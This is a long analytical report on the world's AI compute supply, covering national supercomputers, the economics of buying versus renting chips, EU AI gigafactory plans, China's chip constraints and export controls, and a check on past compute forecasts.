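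Decoupled DiLoCo can also put idle chips to work. In one of Google's experiments, extra chips joined a run for part of the time, so that half of the computing ran at four times the normal rate. Ideally, training would then take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of the original time. Douillard, Rush and colleagues measured 0.62 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 0.80 with ordinary training. The method also worked with two TPU generations in the same run, so older chips could stay useful for longer.

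Linking distant machines could add computing power that the usual counts of AI chips leave out, mainly from consumer graphics cards, but the cards' contribution is tiny so far. Avraham and colleagues report speed and efficiency figures for the Pluralis-8B run which imply that its graphics cards and other machines together had only about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

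## How do these advances affect existing national computing facilities?

A national computing facility is a supercomputer or cluster that a state funds or reserves for research or public use. Its computing power stays fixed between upgrades, while the world's stock of AI compute more than doubles every year, so its share shrinks quickly. A refit with the newest AI chips would slow the decline, but it could also make the facility slower at the scientific simulations that many of its users run.

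### What states already run

America's most powerful university machine is Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It opened to early users in November 2026 with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The Energy Department's newest system, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to OLCF, the laboratory's computing centre. In October 2025, the department announced plans for two much larger machines, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*).

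The table counts each Blackwell or MI355X chip as 2.5 H100e and each GH200, which contains one H100, as 1.

| Machine | Country | AI chips | H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Britain | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,450 | First phase 2024, full size 2025 |
| Lux | United States | 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | 2026 |
| Horizon | United States | 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 | November 2026 |
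| Equinox | United States | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | United States | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250,000 | – |
| LUMI-AI | Finland and five partners | AMD MI430X | – | Second half of 2027 |

Isambard-AI, Lux and Horizon together have less than 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Solstice alone would have about 17%.

The United States also has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on machines owned by many providers, so it has no fixed size in H100e. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024 and has more than 25 private-sector partners. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF is now paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. That money is for coordination, and if it were spent on chips at $2 to $4 an hour each, it would rent only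 200 to 400 H100s for the five years.

In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers together with national governments. It oversees 19 AI Factories, which help small companies and start-ups use AI (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Many are still waiting for their main machine. In January, six were temporarily offering time on existing supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy (Axner, 2026). LUMI-AI, ordered in August, was only the sixth AI Factory purchase (Kelly, 2026).

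Nvidia says European countries have installed or announced 35 supercomputers that use its chips, with a total AI performance of up to 800 exaflops (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (2026)). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The total could equal anywhere from 100,000 to 400,000 H100s, because headline figures use different number formats and often assume that the chips can skip half of the multiplications. For example, Isambard-AI's official figure of 21 exaflops at 8 bits is twice what its H100s can do when they carry out every multiplication.

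H100e is a poor measure for some national machines, such as China's LineShine and Japan's Fugaku, which use general-purpose processors instead of GPUs. LineShine still leads the TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by speed at 64-bit arithmetic, and is about 17 times as fast as Horizon on that measure.

### How quickly does a fixed machine fall behind?

If a facility adds no chips, its share of the world's AI compute falls as fast as the world's stock grows. If the stock grows 3.3x a year, the share falls 36-fold in three years. At the 2.25x a year that AI 2027 projected, it falls 11-fold. Isambard-AI reached full size in the summer of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e, so it had about 450 of every million H100e in the world. By the autumn of 2026, chipmakers had sold about 42 million, and it had about 130 of every million. The next table shows what its share would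 be in the summer of 2028.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Fall in share over three years | World stock, summer 2028 | Isambard-AI's share, per million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25x | 11-fold | 138 million | 40 |
| 2.6x | 18-fold | 213 million | 26 |
| 3.3x | 36-fold | 435 million | 13 |

New purchases have slowed this decline but not stopped it. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the computing power of public clusters grew 1.8x a year, against 2.7x for private ones. The private share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The paper's database covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so these figures are approximate, but the gap is wide. The TOP500 list of November 2026 had 27 new systems, the fewest ever. The list includes some company machines and leaves out many large AI clusters, so this is only weak evidence that public centres are replacing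 their machines more slowly.

Even ambitious national plans are slower than the projected growth in the world's stock of AI compute. In 2025 Britain announced that it would expand its AI Research Resource, which combines Isambard-AI with the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge, 20-fold over five years (Computer Weekly). That is 1.8x a year, the same as the past rate for public clusters. If the world's stock grows 2.6x a year over the same period, it will grow about 119-fold, and the resource's share of it will fall to a sixth of its starting level. On the early-slowdown path described earlier, with chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the stock would grow about 50-fold and the share would still fall by more than half.

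Each dollar buys about 30% more computing power than the year before. If the total supply grows 2.6x a year, a state would have to double its spending every year to keep its share (2.6 ÷ 1.3 = 2), and no research budget can do that for long.

But share is mainly a measure of competitiveness, and a researcher cares more about what the machine can do. If every chip in Isambard-AI worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of its 16-bit speed, the total would be:

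5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 4% of the compute used for Grok 4, and enough to repeat the internet run Covenant-72B in under three days.

Isambard-AI had close to 4,000 users after a year, and every call for applications drew more requests than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. If the users shared its chips equally, each would get 1.4. But most projects don't need thousands of chips. In the first months of 2025, almost 60 projects together used about 100,000 chip-hours on the small first phase. The full machine now provides that many in less than a day.

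### New chips are weaker at simulation

Public supercomputers have traditionally run simulations of weather, materials, stars and nuclear physics. These programs repeat calculations over many steps, and small rounding errors can build up, so most of them use 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, while a 16-bit number keeps only three or four. AI models still work with the shorter numbers, so chip designers now favour low precision.

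The table shows the effect on public machines. Speeds are from the TOP500's 64-bit benchmark, in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second) for each machine and teraflops (10¹²) for each chip. The Isambard-AI result comes from IT Pro's *Inside Isambard-AI*.

| Machine | 64-bit speed | 64-bit speed per chip | 64-bit speed per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 216 petaflops | 40 teraflops | 40 teraflops |
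| Lux | 221 petaflops | 55 teraflops | 22 teraflops |
| Horizon | 132 petaflops | 33 teraflops | 13 teraflops |

Horizon has almost twice Isambard-AI's AI computing power but only about 60% of its 64-bit speed. Yarbrough reports that Horizon improves on TACC's older machine, Frontera, by 10x for simulation and more than 100x for AI. LUMI-AI should have about ten times LUMI's AI capacity but less than twice its conventional computing power, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*.

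A machine's 64-bit speed depends partly on who supplies its chips. The AMD MI355X chips in Lux have a peak 64-bit speed of 78 teraflops each, more than twice that of the chips in Horizon, and about the same 8-bit speed. TACC will add ordinary processors to Horizon in early 2027, which should raise its peak 64-bit speed from 140 to 180 petaflops.

### Old halls and old software

Newer machines also need buildings that most centres don't have. Alam (2024), chief technology officer at Bristol's supercomputing centre, said that renting space for Isambard-AI was expensive and that no available data centre could take its liquid-cooled cabinets, which draw hundreds of kilowatts each. A new building would have cost even more and taken too long, so her team put the machine in a modular data centre, made in a factory and assembled on a prepared site. The project took under 18 months, compared with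 the usual three to five years, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025).

TACC rented space for Horizon on a commercial campus near Austin that will have over 85 MW of capacity and that its owner designed for dense AI racks (TACC (2024)). Horizon has a new liquid-cooled hall there with 20 MW of power, four times that of the Isambard-AI site.

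A centre with a modern hall can reuse it for new chips. Suppose Bristol replaced its 5,448 H100s with Nvidia's Rubin chips on the same 5 MW supply. The H100s draw about 3.8 MW at 700 watts each, and a Rubin chip reportedly draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 1,700 to 2,100 Rubin chips. At 8.8 H100e per chip, the site would have 15,000 to 19,000 H100e, around three times as much as now. The world's stock of AI compute triples in a little over a year. The machine would also lose at least 60% of its 64-bit speed, because it would have far fewer chips and a Rubin chip is slightly slower than an H100 at 64-bit arithmetic.

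Software makes it harder to change supplier. Many GPU programs use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which does not run on AMD's chips. AI researchers usually write their models in frameworks that support both makers' chips, so they can switch fairly easily. A team with its own CUDA code for a simulation has to translate it, tune it for the new chip and check that the results still agree. This work falls to the users and is not included in the purchase price. AMD plans to use part of its time on Lux for development and testing, and to help partners get more performance from the machine.

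### What keeps an older machine useful?

Software improvements let existing chips do more work. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, which is near the low end of the estimates given earlier, Isambard-AI will be able to do work in 2028 that would have taken eight times as many chips in 2025. Its share of the world's compute won't recover, because everyone else has the same methods. Isambard-AI may also miss some of the gain, because it lacks 4-bit arithmetic and is too small to benefit from improvements that help mainly in very large training runs.

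Older chips are also good enough for serving trained models. Bristol is preparing an inference service for Isambard-AI, using research by the company Doubleword on producing tokens more cheaply. The machine's total speed at 8 bits is about 15 times the 4-bit speed of one Nvidia GB200 rack. Epoch AI estimates that such a rack produces 400,000 tokens per second, so Isambard-AI could produce at most 6 million. A tenth of the machine could then serve about 50,000 people if they used tokens at the average rate of Meta's employees. The true number would be lower, because Isambard-AI has fast links between only four chips at a time and coding agents send very long prompts, but the service would still reach far more people than a few training projects.

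Some centres extend a machine instead of replacing it. For example, Axner's slides list an AI upgrade for MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. A centre can run the new chips with its existing storage, support staff and user accounts if it has enough spare power and cooling.

Smaller countries can gain a lot by pooling their money. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI-AI, about 5% of the price. Its share will provide more computing power and storage than Olivia, Norway's most powerful national supercomputer, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Norwegian researchers will have to depend on a site in Finland, but Finland has cheap low-carbon electricity and a cold climate.

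Public centres could also use Google's method for slow links to train models together, but Isambard-AI and Horizon combined would still have only about 1% of Colossus 2's computing power.

### Quantum processors in supercomputing centres

Several public centres are connecting quantum processors to their supercomputers, both for problems in chemistry and physics and to learn how to run quantum computers. These processors do not add to AI compute.

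The best-documented example is in Japan, where researchers used an IBM Heron processor with Fugaku to calculate the lowest energy of molecules. Seelam, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Architecture of a Quantum-Centric Supercomputer*, describe how the two machines divide the work:

1. A classical computer translates the molecule into a circuit for the qubits.
2. The quantum processor runs the circuit many times. Each run gives one possible arrangement of the electrons.
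3. The supercomputer repairs samples that have the wrong number of electrons because of noise.
4. It selects a subset of the arrangements and finds the lowest energy that a combination of them can produce. This is the heaviest step.
5. It uses the answer to improve the repairs, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the energy settles.

The largest circuits had 77 qubits and 10,570 gates, and the biggest run used 6,400 of Fugaku's roughly 152,000 nodes. The quantum processor ran only at the start, so it and Fugaku didn't need to be in the same building, and each could keep its own job queue.

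In a later experiment, Shirakawa and colleagues sent the results back to the quantum processor, which then produced better samples. This loop needs both machines at once. The team used a Heron processor at the same site as Fugaku, and reserved half of Fugaku at first and later almost all of it. Few centres could do this often, because thousands of other users would have to wait.

Users have made only modest gains so far. Seelam and colleagues, who work for IBM, say these methods can handle molecules too large for exact diagonalisation, a classical method that considers every possible arrangement of the electrons. This does not show that the quantum processor gave a better answer than the best classical calculation, because chemists also have good approximate methods. Buchs and colleagues, writing for a group of more than 20 supercomputing centres, say that quantum computers have yet to reach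 the scale needed for practical applications. They add that classical machines have to prepare the circuits, check the results and correct for noise. A quantum processor can therefore increase the load on a public supercomputer.

EuroHPC is integrating European quantum computers with its supercomputers, and in November 2026 Oak Ridge, IBM and AMD launched a platform for designing quantum and classical systems together (ORNL's *The Genesis Mission*). IBM, which sells quantum computers, expects integration to develop in three phases, from a quantum processor that takes on occasional jobs to a single machine designed around both technologies. A centre that connects a small quantum computer today mostly gains experience, much of which it could get through the cloud.

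### Buy, rent or reserve?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, distinguishes four ways for a state to provide compute: general-purpose machines, machines built for AI, decentralised provision and provision through the market. Most countries combine several of these. A government with a new budget mainly has to choose whether to buy chips, rent them or arrange for private companies to provide them.

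Isambard-AI allows a rough comparison of buying and renting. It cost £225 million (insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025)), or about $300 million at the time. Chips at around £25,000 each made up some 60% of that. Renting the same number of H100s would cost:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 to $4 = $95 million to $191 million a year

The purchase therefore pays for itself in 1.6 to 3.1 years of full use, excluding the cost of electricity and the centre's staff of about 35. If half the chips stood idle, it would take twice as long. With demand as high as Bristol reports, owning the machine is probably cheaper over five years. Renting is better for a short project or for a programme whose number of users is still uncertain.

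A state that decides to buy can also spread the purchase over several years. Bristol installed 168 chips in 2024 and the other 5,280 in 2025. Oak Ridge is following Lux with a larger machine, Discovery, in 2028 (ORNL). The usual argument for buying in stages is that later chips are better value. The table compares spending 300 units of money at the start with spending 100 at the start of each of the first three years. It assumes that one unit of money buys one unit of computing capacity in the first year and that this amount grows by 30% each year.

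| | All at once | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in the first year | 300 | 100 |
| Capacity from the third year | 300 | 399 |
| Total work over three years | 900 | 729 |
| Total work over five years | 1,500 | 1,527 |

Over five years, buying in stages provides almost the same total computing work as buying everything at once, because the extra capacity only makes up for the slow start. If chip prices stopped improving, which the memory shortage might cause, the staged purchase would provide 20% less. The better reason to buy in stages is that a centre can see what its users need before it spends the rest, and it always has some recent hardware, with newer number formats and more memory.

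Public purchases are slow. TACC chose Horizon's site in August 2024, and by the time the machine opened, Nvidia was already shipping the next generation of chips. Renting avoids this problem because a cloud company can offer new chips as soon as it installs them. But the customer must pay the market price, which can rise, as it did in early 2026.

Supporters of public ownership care about control as well as cost. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, argues that governments and businesses that rely on foreign AI models are vulnerable because the models' owners can cut off access without warning. Health researchers also use Isambard-AI for patient data that they would not want to send elsewhere. A national machine protects its users from a sudden loss of service, but its owner could still lose access to new chips. A company owned by the French state is building LUMI-AI, but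 The Next Web notes that the machine's accelerators are American. The next upgrade will need a supplier and an export licence, and will have to wait its turn among other orders.

States can also get capacity from companies without paying the full price. Companies have offered $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). If all of it were computing time at $2 to $4 per H100-hour, it would pay for 68,000 to 137,000 H100s for a year, or at least 12 times the size of Isambard-AI. The real amount is smaller because the total includes software. Companies can also decline to renew their offers, and researchers who build their work around one company's tools may find it hard to switch.

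Lux divides the cost differently, with AMD investing in the machine alongside the Energy Department. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the rest go to AMD and other paying partners. A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 320 chips continuously. The department gets a machine sooner and with less public money, but scientists can use only half of it, and the minimum purchase is too large for most university groups or start-ups.

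## How will future supply be divided among countries?

A country's share of the world's AI compute depends almost entirely on the commercial data centres on its territory, because national facilities hold so little of the total. The United States will probably still host well over half in 2031. Other countries' shares will depend on whether they build the sites they have announced and whether American export rules allow them to buy chips.

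### A regional forecast for 2031

*Europe 2031* divides its projected total of 373 GW among four regions. It also describes an alternative in which Europe decides in 2026 to build far more. The gigawatt figures below are each region's share multiplied by the total, which includes cooling.

| Region | Default share | Default capacity | Share if Europe expands | Capacity if Europe expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
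| United States | Just under 70% | about 255 GW | about 59% | about 220 GW |
| China | about 15% | about 56 GW | about 13.5% | about 50 GW |
| Rest of the world | about 11% | about 41 GW | Slightly lower | about 40 GW |
| Europe | Slightly above 5% | about 21 GW | 15% | about 56 GW |

The alternative shares add up to about 99% because the published changes are rounded.

Only the European figure comes from a full count of sites. Juijn and colleagues searched press releases, newspapers and existing datasets for AI data centres of at least 10 MW. They found about 2 GW that should be running by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. China's 15% comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. For the rest of the world, Juijn and colleagues listed gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries, which total almost 24 GW. The United States' share is the remainder, so an error in any other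 region's figure changes it too.

The forecast uses more generous assumptions for the rest of the world than for Europe. The rest of the world's 11% share is about 41 GW, of which about 17 GW must come from smaller sites or sites not yet announced. Europe's 21 GW includes no such allowance.

Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that companies may never build some of the announced European sites. But some plans are not public yet, the database may omit others, and ordinary data centres may also hold some AI chips. They think these errors partly cancel out, though a few large projects could prevent that. AI World, which keeps a separate count, finds that the ten largest projects make up more than half of Europe's planned capacity. It also warns that a private project, such as one Volt plans in the Netherlands, could be counted twice if it becomes an EU-backed site.

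Industry data suggest that 21 GW is ambitious. Colocation companies, which rent data-centre space to others, expect to grow from 10.4 GW of IT power in 2026 to 23.6 GW in 2031, according to MUFG's *Europe Data Center Market* (2026). Including power for cooling, that is an increase of about 16 to 18 GW, and not all of it is for AI. To add 19 GW of AI capacity over the same period, Europe would also need AI and cloud companies to build many large sites for themselves.

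In *Europe 2031*, Europe's share of the world total rises from about 5% today to 8% in 2028 and then falls. On the early-slowdown path described earlier, 8% would be about 14 GW at the end of 2028, seven times Europe's expected capacity at the end of 2026. Europe would add only 7 GW over the next three years. Part of the later fall in its share probably reflects sites that have not been announced yet rather than a real slowdown.

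### Does building in Europe add to the world total?

Juijn and colleagues argue that more data centres in Europe would change the regional shares but probably not the world total. Chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum, so sending more chips to Paris would leave fewer for Texas or Abu Dhabi. In the alternative case, the United States' share falls by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5. China's share falls less because it is replacing American chips with its own.

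This holds as long as chips are the limit. If American sites had to leave chips in storage for lack of power, a European site with a ready grid connection would add to the compute in use. Juijn and colleagues accept that Europe could bring capacity online sooner if it offered power faster, but are unsure whether it would. The industry experts surveyed for Roland Berger's *AI infrastructure* named grid access and energy costs among Europe's main obstacles, so this gain is likely to be small.

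### The EU's seven gigafactories

The European Union's main plan is to support up to seven AI gigafactories, large data centres that private consortia would build and run. Of the budget of about €30 billion, the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and companies the rest, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Governments would mostly pay by committing to buy computing time, which gives investors a guaranteed customer.

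Much of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is still uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which governments have not agreed on yet.

The tender is also behind schedule. It opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that nobody had bid by 22 October and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. Bidders often wait until the last days, so the lack of early offers is only weak evidence of low interest. In November the EU delayed one of the two lots again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to commit funds, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a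 Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The five firms in the Nordic-Baltic bid, which include Nokia and Telia, want to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as one facility.

In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Even without further delays, the sites would open in the second half of 2028.

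Reports differ on how many chips the sites must have. Open Future gives minimums of 75,000 for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones, or 600,000 in total. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives ranges of 25,000 to 75,000 for each medium site and 40,000 to 100,000 for each large one, or 220,000 to 600,000 in total.

The budget fits the low end better. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion (about $34 billion) would pay for roughly 0.7 to 0.9 GW. A Rubin chip needs about 3.6 to 5.8 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so that capacity could power about 120,000 to 240,000 chips. Reaching 600,000 would require much more private money or much cheaper chips.

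Finding customers may be as hard as raising money. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, argued in 2025 that demand will decide whether the investment pays off, but that the plan treats a lack of compute as Europe's main problem. It suggested that each site either sign up one or a few very large customers or serve many smaller ones. The guaranteed public purchases help, but only for the capacity that governments buy.

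### How many gigawatts is 15%?

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2030. His blueprint puts the current share at under 5% (B.T., *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet*, 2026). A coalition that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026).

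The Commission has only agreed to review the 15% figure, although NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) calls it an EU target. The blueprint is not binding, and the public can comment until 22 January 2027 (The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026)).

What 15% means in gigawatts depends on the world total in 2030:

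| Basis for the world total | World AI capacity, 2030 | 15% of it |
|---|---|---|
| IEA's November outlook, plus existing capacity | about 120 GW | 18 GW |
| McKinsey, IT power only | about 154 GW | 23 GW, or 28 to 32 GW with cooling |
| Early-slowdown path, close to *Europe 2031* | about 300 GW | 45 GW |

The McKinsey row uses a forecast from *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026) of about 220 GW for all data centres, about 70% of it for AI. Across McKinsey's range of 170 to 300 GW, Europe's 15% share of the AI portion would be 18 to 32 GW before accounting for cooling.

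If the world builds as slowly as the IEA expects, Europe's known projects could nearly meet the target, provided they open on time. But the IEA's total is low because of shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections, which would delay European sites too. On the higher path, Europe's capacity would have to grow from 2 GW to 45 GW in four years, or about 2.2x a year. The seven gigafactories would provide less than 1% of world capacity in any of these cases.

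The cost is far above current plans. Adding 16 GW to reach the lowest figure would cost $640 billion to $800 billion, and adding 43 GW to reach the highest would cost $1.7 trillion to $2.2 trillion. The EU estimates that keeping up with AI will cost around €500 billion ($570 billion), most of it private money. That would buy 11 to 14 GW if all of it went into data centres, but it also has to cover minerals and energy.

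### China's own chips

Chinese companies have 5% of the world's computing power but about 11.5% of its gigawatts, because their chips are less efficient. *Europe 2031* projects that their share of gigawatts will rise to 15%. If the efficiency gap stays the same, that would be about 7% of computing power. Huawei's published plans suggest that the gap will widen, so the share could be lower.

China cannot buy the machines it would need to close that gap. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older equipment. That equipment has to expose some layers several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

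That figure probably understates what Huawei could sell, because the company had a stockpile of processor dies. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through intermediaries in breach of American rules. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of HBM. Two million dies would be enough for a million chips, but the 7 million memory stacks that Chinese buyers had stored from Samsung would be enough for only about 875,000. Those 875,000 chips would equal about 670,000 H100e, less than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

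Once the stockpile runs out, China will need its own HBM. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the country's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei plans to use memory of its own design in later chips, which could ease the shortage.

These volumes make the 15% forecast look hard to reach. China would have to go from about 3.5 GW at the start of 2026 to 56 GW at the end of 2031, adding almost 9 GW a year on average. If each chip drew 700 watts, like the 910C, that would take 5 to 6 million chips a year, 25 to 30 times Kessler's figure. Later chips will draw more power, so the number could be smaller, but China would still need to expand its factories enormously or obtain many foreign chips.

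### Foreign chips and the November rule

A change in American policy could alter China's supply faster than building a new factory would. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That December, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A million H200s would have doubled the Chinese stock. Sales also depend on the Chinese government, which had already discouraged companies from buying the weaker H20.

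Chinese laboratories can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could greatly reduce the compute that Chinese developers use, but it hardly changes a forecast of how much compute each country hosts, because a data centre in Malaysia that loses a Chinese customer can rent the same chips to someone else.

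### Do the controls slow China?

Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, is affected by the new rule. In the worst case, where it loses all overseas access, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that the total computing power of Huawei's yearly output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would still grow, but Nvidia's would grow much faster. If he is right, China can reach 7% of the world's computing power only with large imports or a sharp increase in production after 2027.

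Nvidia's Huang, by contrast, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion because the controls reduce its sales, but some evidence supports it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

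The two sides are partly forecasting different periods. Even if the prototype succeeds in 2030, a factory would need many such machines and time to install them, so China would gain little compute from them by 2031. Until then, the controls probably reduce China's compute. In the 2030s, China may also have a domestic industry that it would have built more slowly without the controls.

### The Gulf states and India

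The Gulf and India have announced far more than they have built. *Europe 2031* lists 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, three projects totalling 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and three totalling 5 GW in India. One Saudi project and one Indian project are only memorandums of understanding, which do not commit anyone to build.

Export licences are a useful check on the Gulf announcements. In November 2025 the United States authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At 1,400 watts per chip, all 70,000 would need about 0.2 to 0.25 GW with overheads, or 3% of the 8.5 GW announced in the two countries. The first stage of the Emirati campus, due in 2026, was also small, at 200 MW.

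India's public programme had made about 38,000 GPUs available to researchers and start-ups by late 2025. If each GPU drew as much power as an H100, together they would need 50 to 70 MW, roughly 1% of the 5 GW announced. Private companies own other chips in India, but the largest projects are still mostly plans. Reliance, the conglomerate behind the 3 GW project, announced its investment plan only in February 2026.

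### Who controls chips hosted abroad?

Who can use a chip depends on more than its location. The host government can regulate or even seize the site, the owner decides which customers to serve, and the American government decides whether to license the next shipment. At the Emirati campus, G42 is building the first gigawatt, which OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate.

Forecasts by location therefore differ from forecasts by company. Deloitte expects companies from outside the United States and China to raise their share of AI compute from 10% to about 20% by 2030. *Europe 2031* places only about 17% of capacity outside those two countries in 2031, and American companies will own part of that. For Deloitte's forecast to hold, European, Gulf and Asian companies would need to own nearly all the new sites in their regions and some elsewhere. That looks unlikely while Epoch AI finds that five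 American companies' share is rising.

Europe also depends on American companies. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to a European Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The EU's planned AI gigafactories would have European operators, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that their chips will still be American.

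Juijn and colleagues argue that hosting a large share of AI compute gives a region leverage, because a foreign government would hesitate to cut off a place where its own companies have so much equipment. This is plausible for hardware already in the country, but hosting gives less protection against losing access to the models. According to Roland Berger, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two strongest models overnight in June 2026. A European data centre could still have run open models, but not those two.

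## How accurate have compute forecasts been, and why do current ones disagree?

AI 2027's April 2025 forecast is the easiest to check because it gives yearly figures for several quantities. Its estimate of the number of chips has held up well, but it greatly underestimated their power.

### The April 2025 forecast after twenty months

The table compares the forecast with estimates based on Epoch AI's data. The figures for the end of 2026 are projections that assume sales in each quarter of 2026 were 2.5 times those in the same quarter of 2025.

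| Quantity | Forecast | Sold, from Epoch AI's data | Running, if installation takes one or two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13–14 million | – |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million | 12–16 million |
| Power with cooling, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 26–32 GW | 18–27 GW |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 52–55 million | 33–44 million |

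AI 2027 defines an H100e slightly differently from Epoch AI, multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, but both methods give nearly the same result for most chips. Whether "available" compute means chips sold or chips running makes a bigger difference. The forecast of 18 million was not a miss, because it lies between the total for chips sold and the total for chips running.

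Some of that accuracy was luck. AI 2027 started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's less complete data give 6.9 million. AI 2027 forecast that the stock would grow 2.1x in 2025, but it grew about 2.9x. The high starting point made up for the low growth forecast in 2025, but it no longer does by the end of 2026, when sales will probably exceed the forecast by about a third.

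The forecast for the leading developer was also close. Growth of 3.4x from AI 2027's estimate of 460,000 H100e would have given OpenAI about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.7 million.

Power is harder to compare, because published figures for early 2026 range from over 10 GW to about 30 GW, even though both are consistent with the same chips. The Decoder's figure of over 10 GW covers only the chips. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 brought their rated power to about 13 GW, and multiplying by the usual factor of 2 to 2.5 for overheads gives 26 to 32 GW.

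AI 2027's 15 GW forecast includes cooling, so it was too low even if chips take two quarters to install. AI 2027 assumed that new hardware in 2025 would need 750 watts per H100e, but with overheads, a B200 needs 950 to 1,190 watts per H100e and an H100 needs at least 1,400. The world therefore reached about 30 GW roughly a year earlier than AI 2027 forecast. Anyone who had used the forecast to plan power stations would have built far too few, even though the number of chips was about right.

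### Large revisions since 2024

In September 2024, when many people already worried about a shortage of AI chips, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues argued that generative AI was unlikely to cause a lasting one. Their study for the research institute of the consultancy BCG, *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (2024), assumed high demand and moderate supply, and projected that inference would use only about 34% of the AI compute in data centres by 2028.

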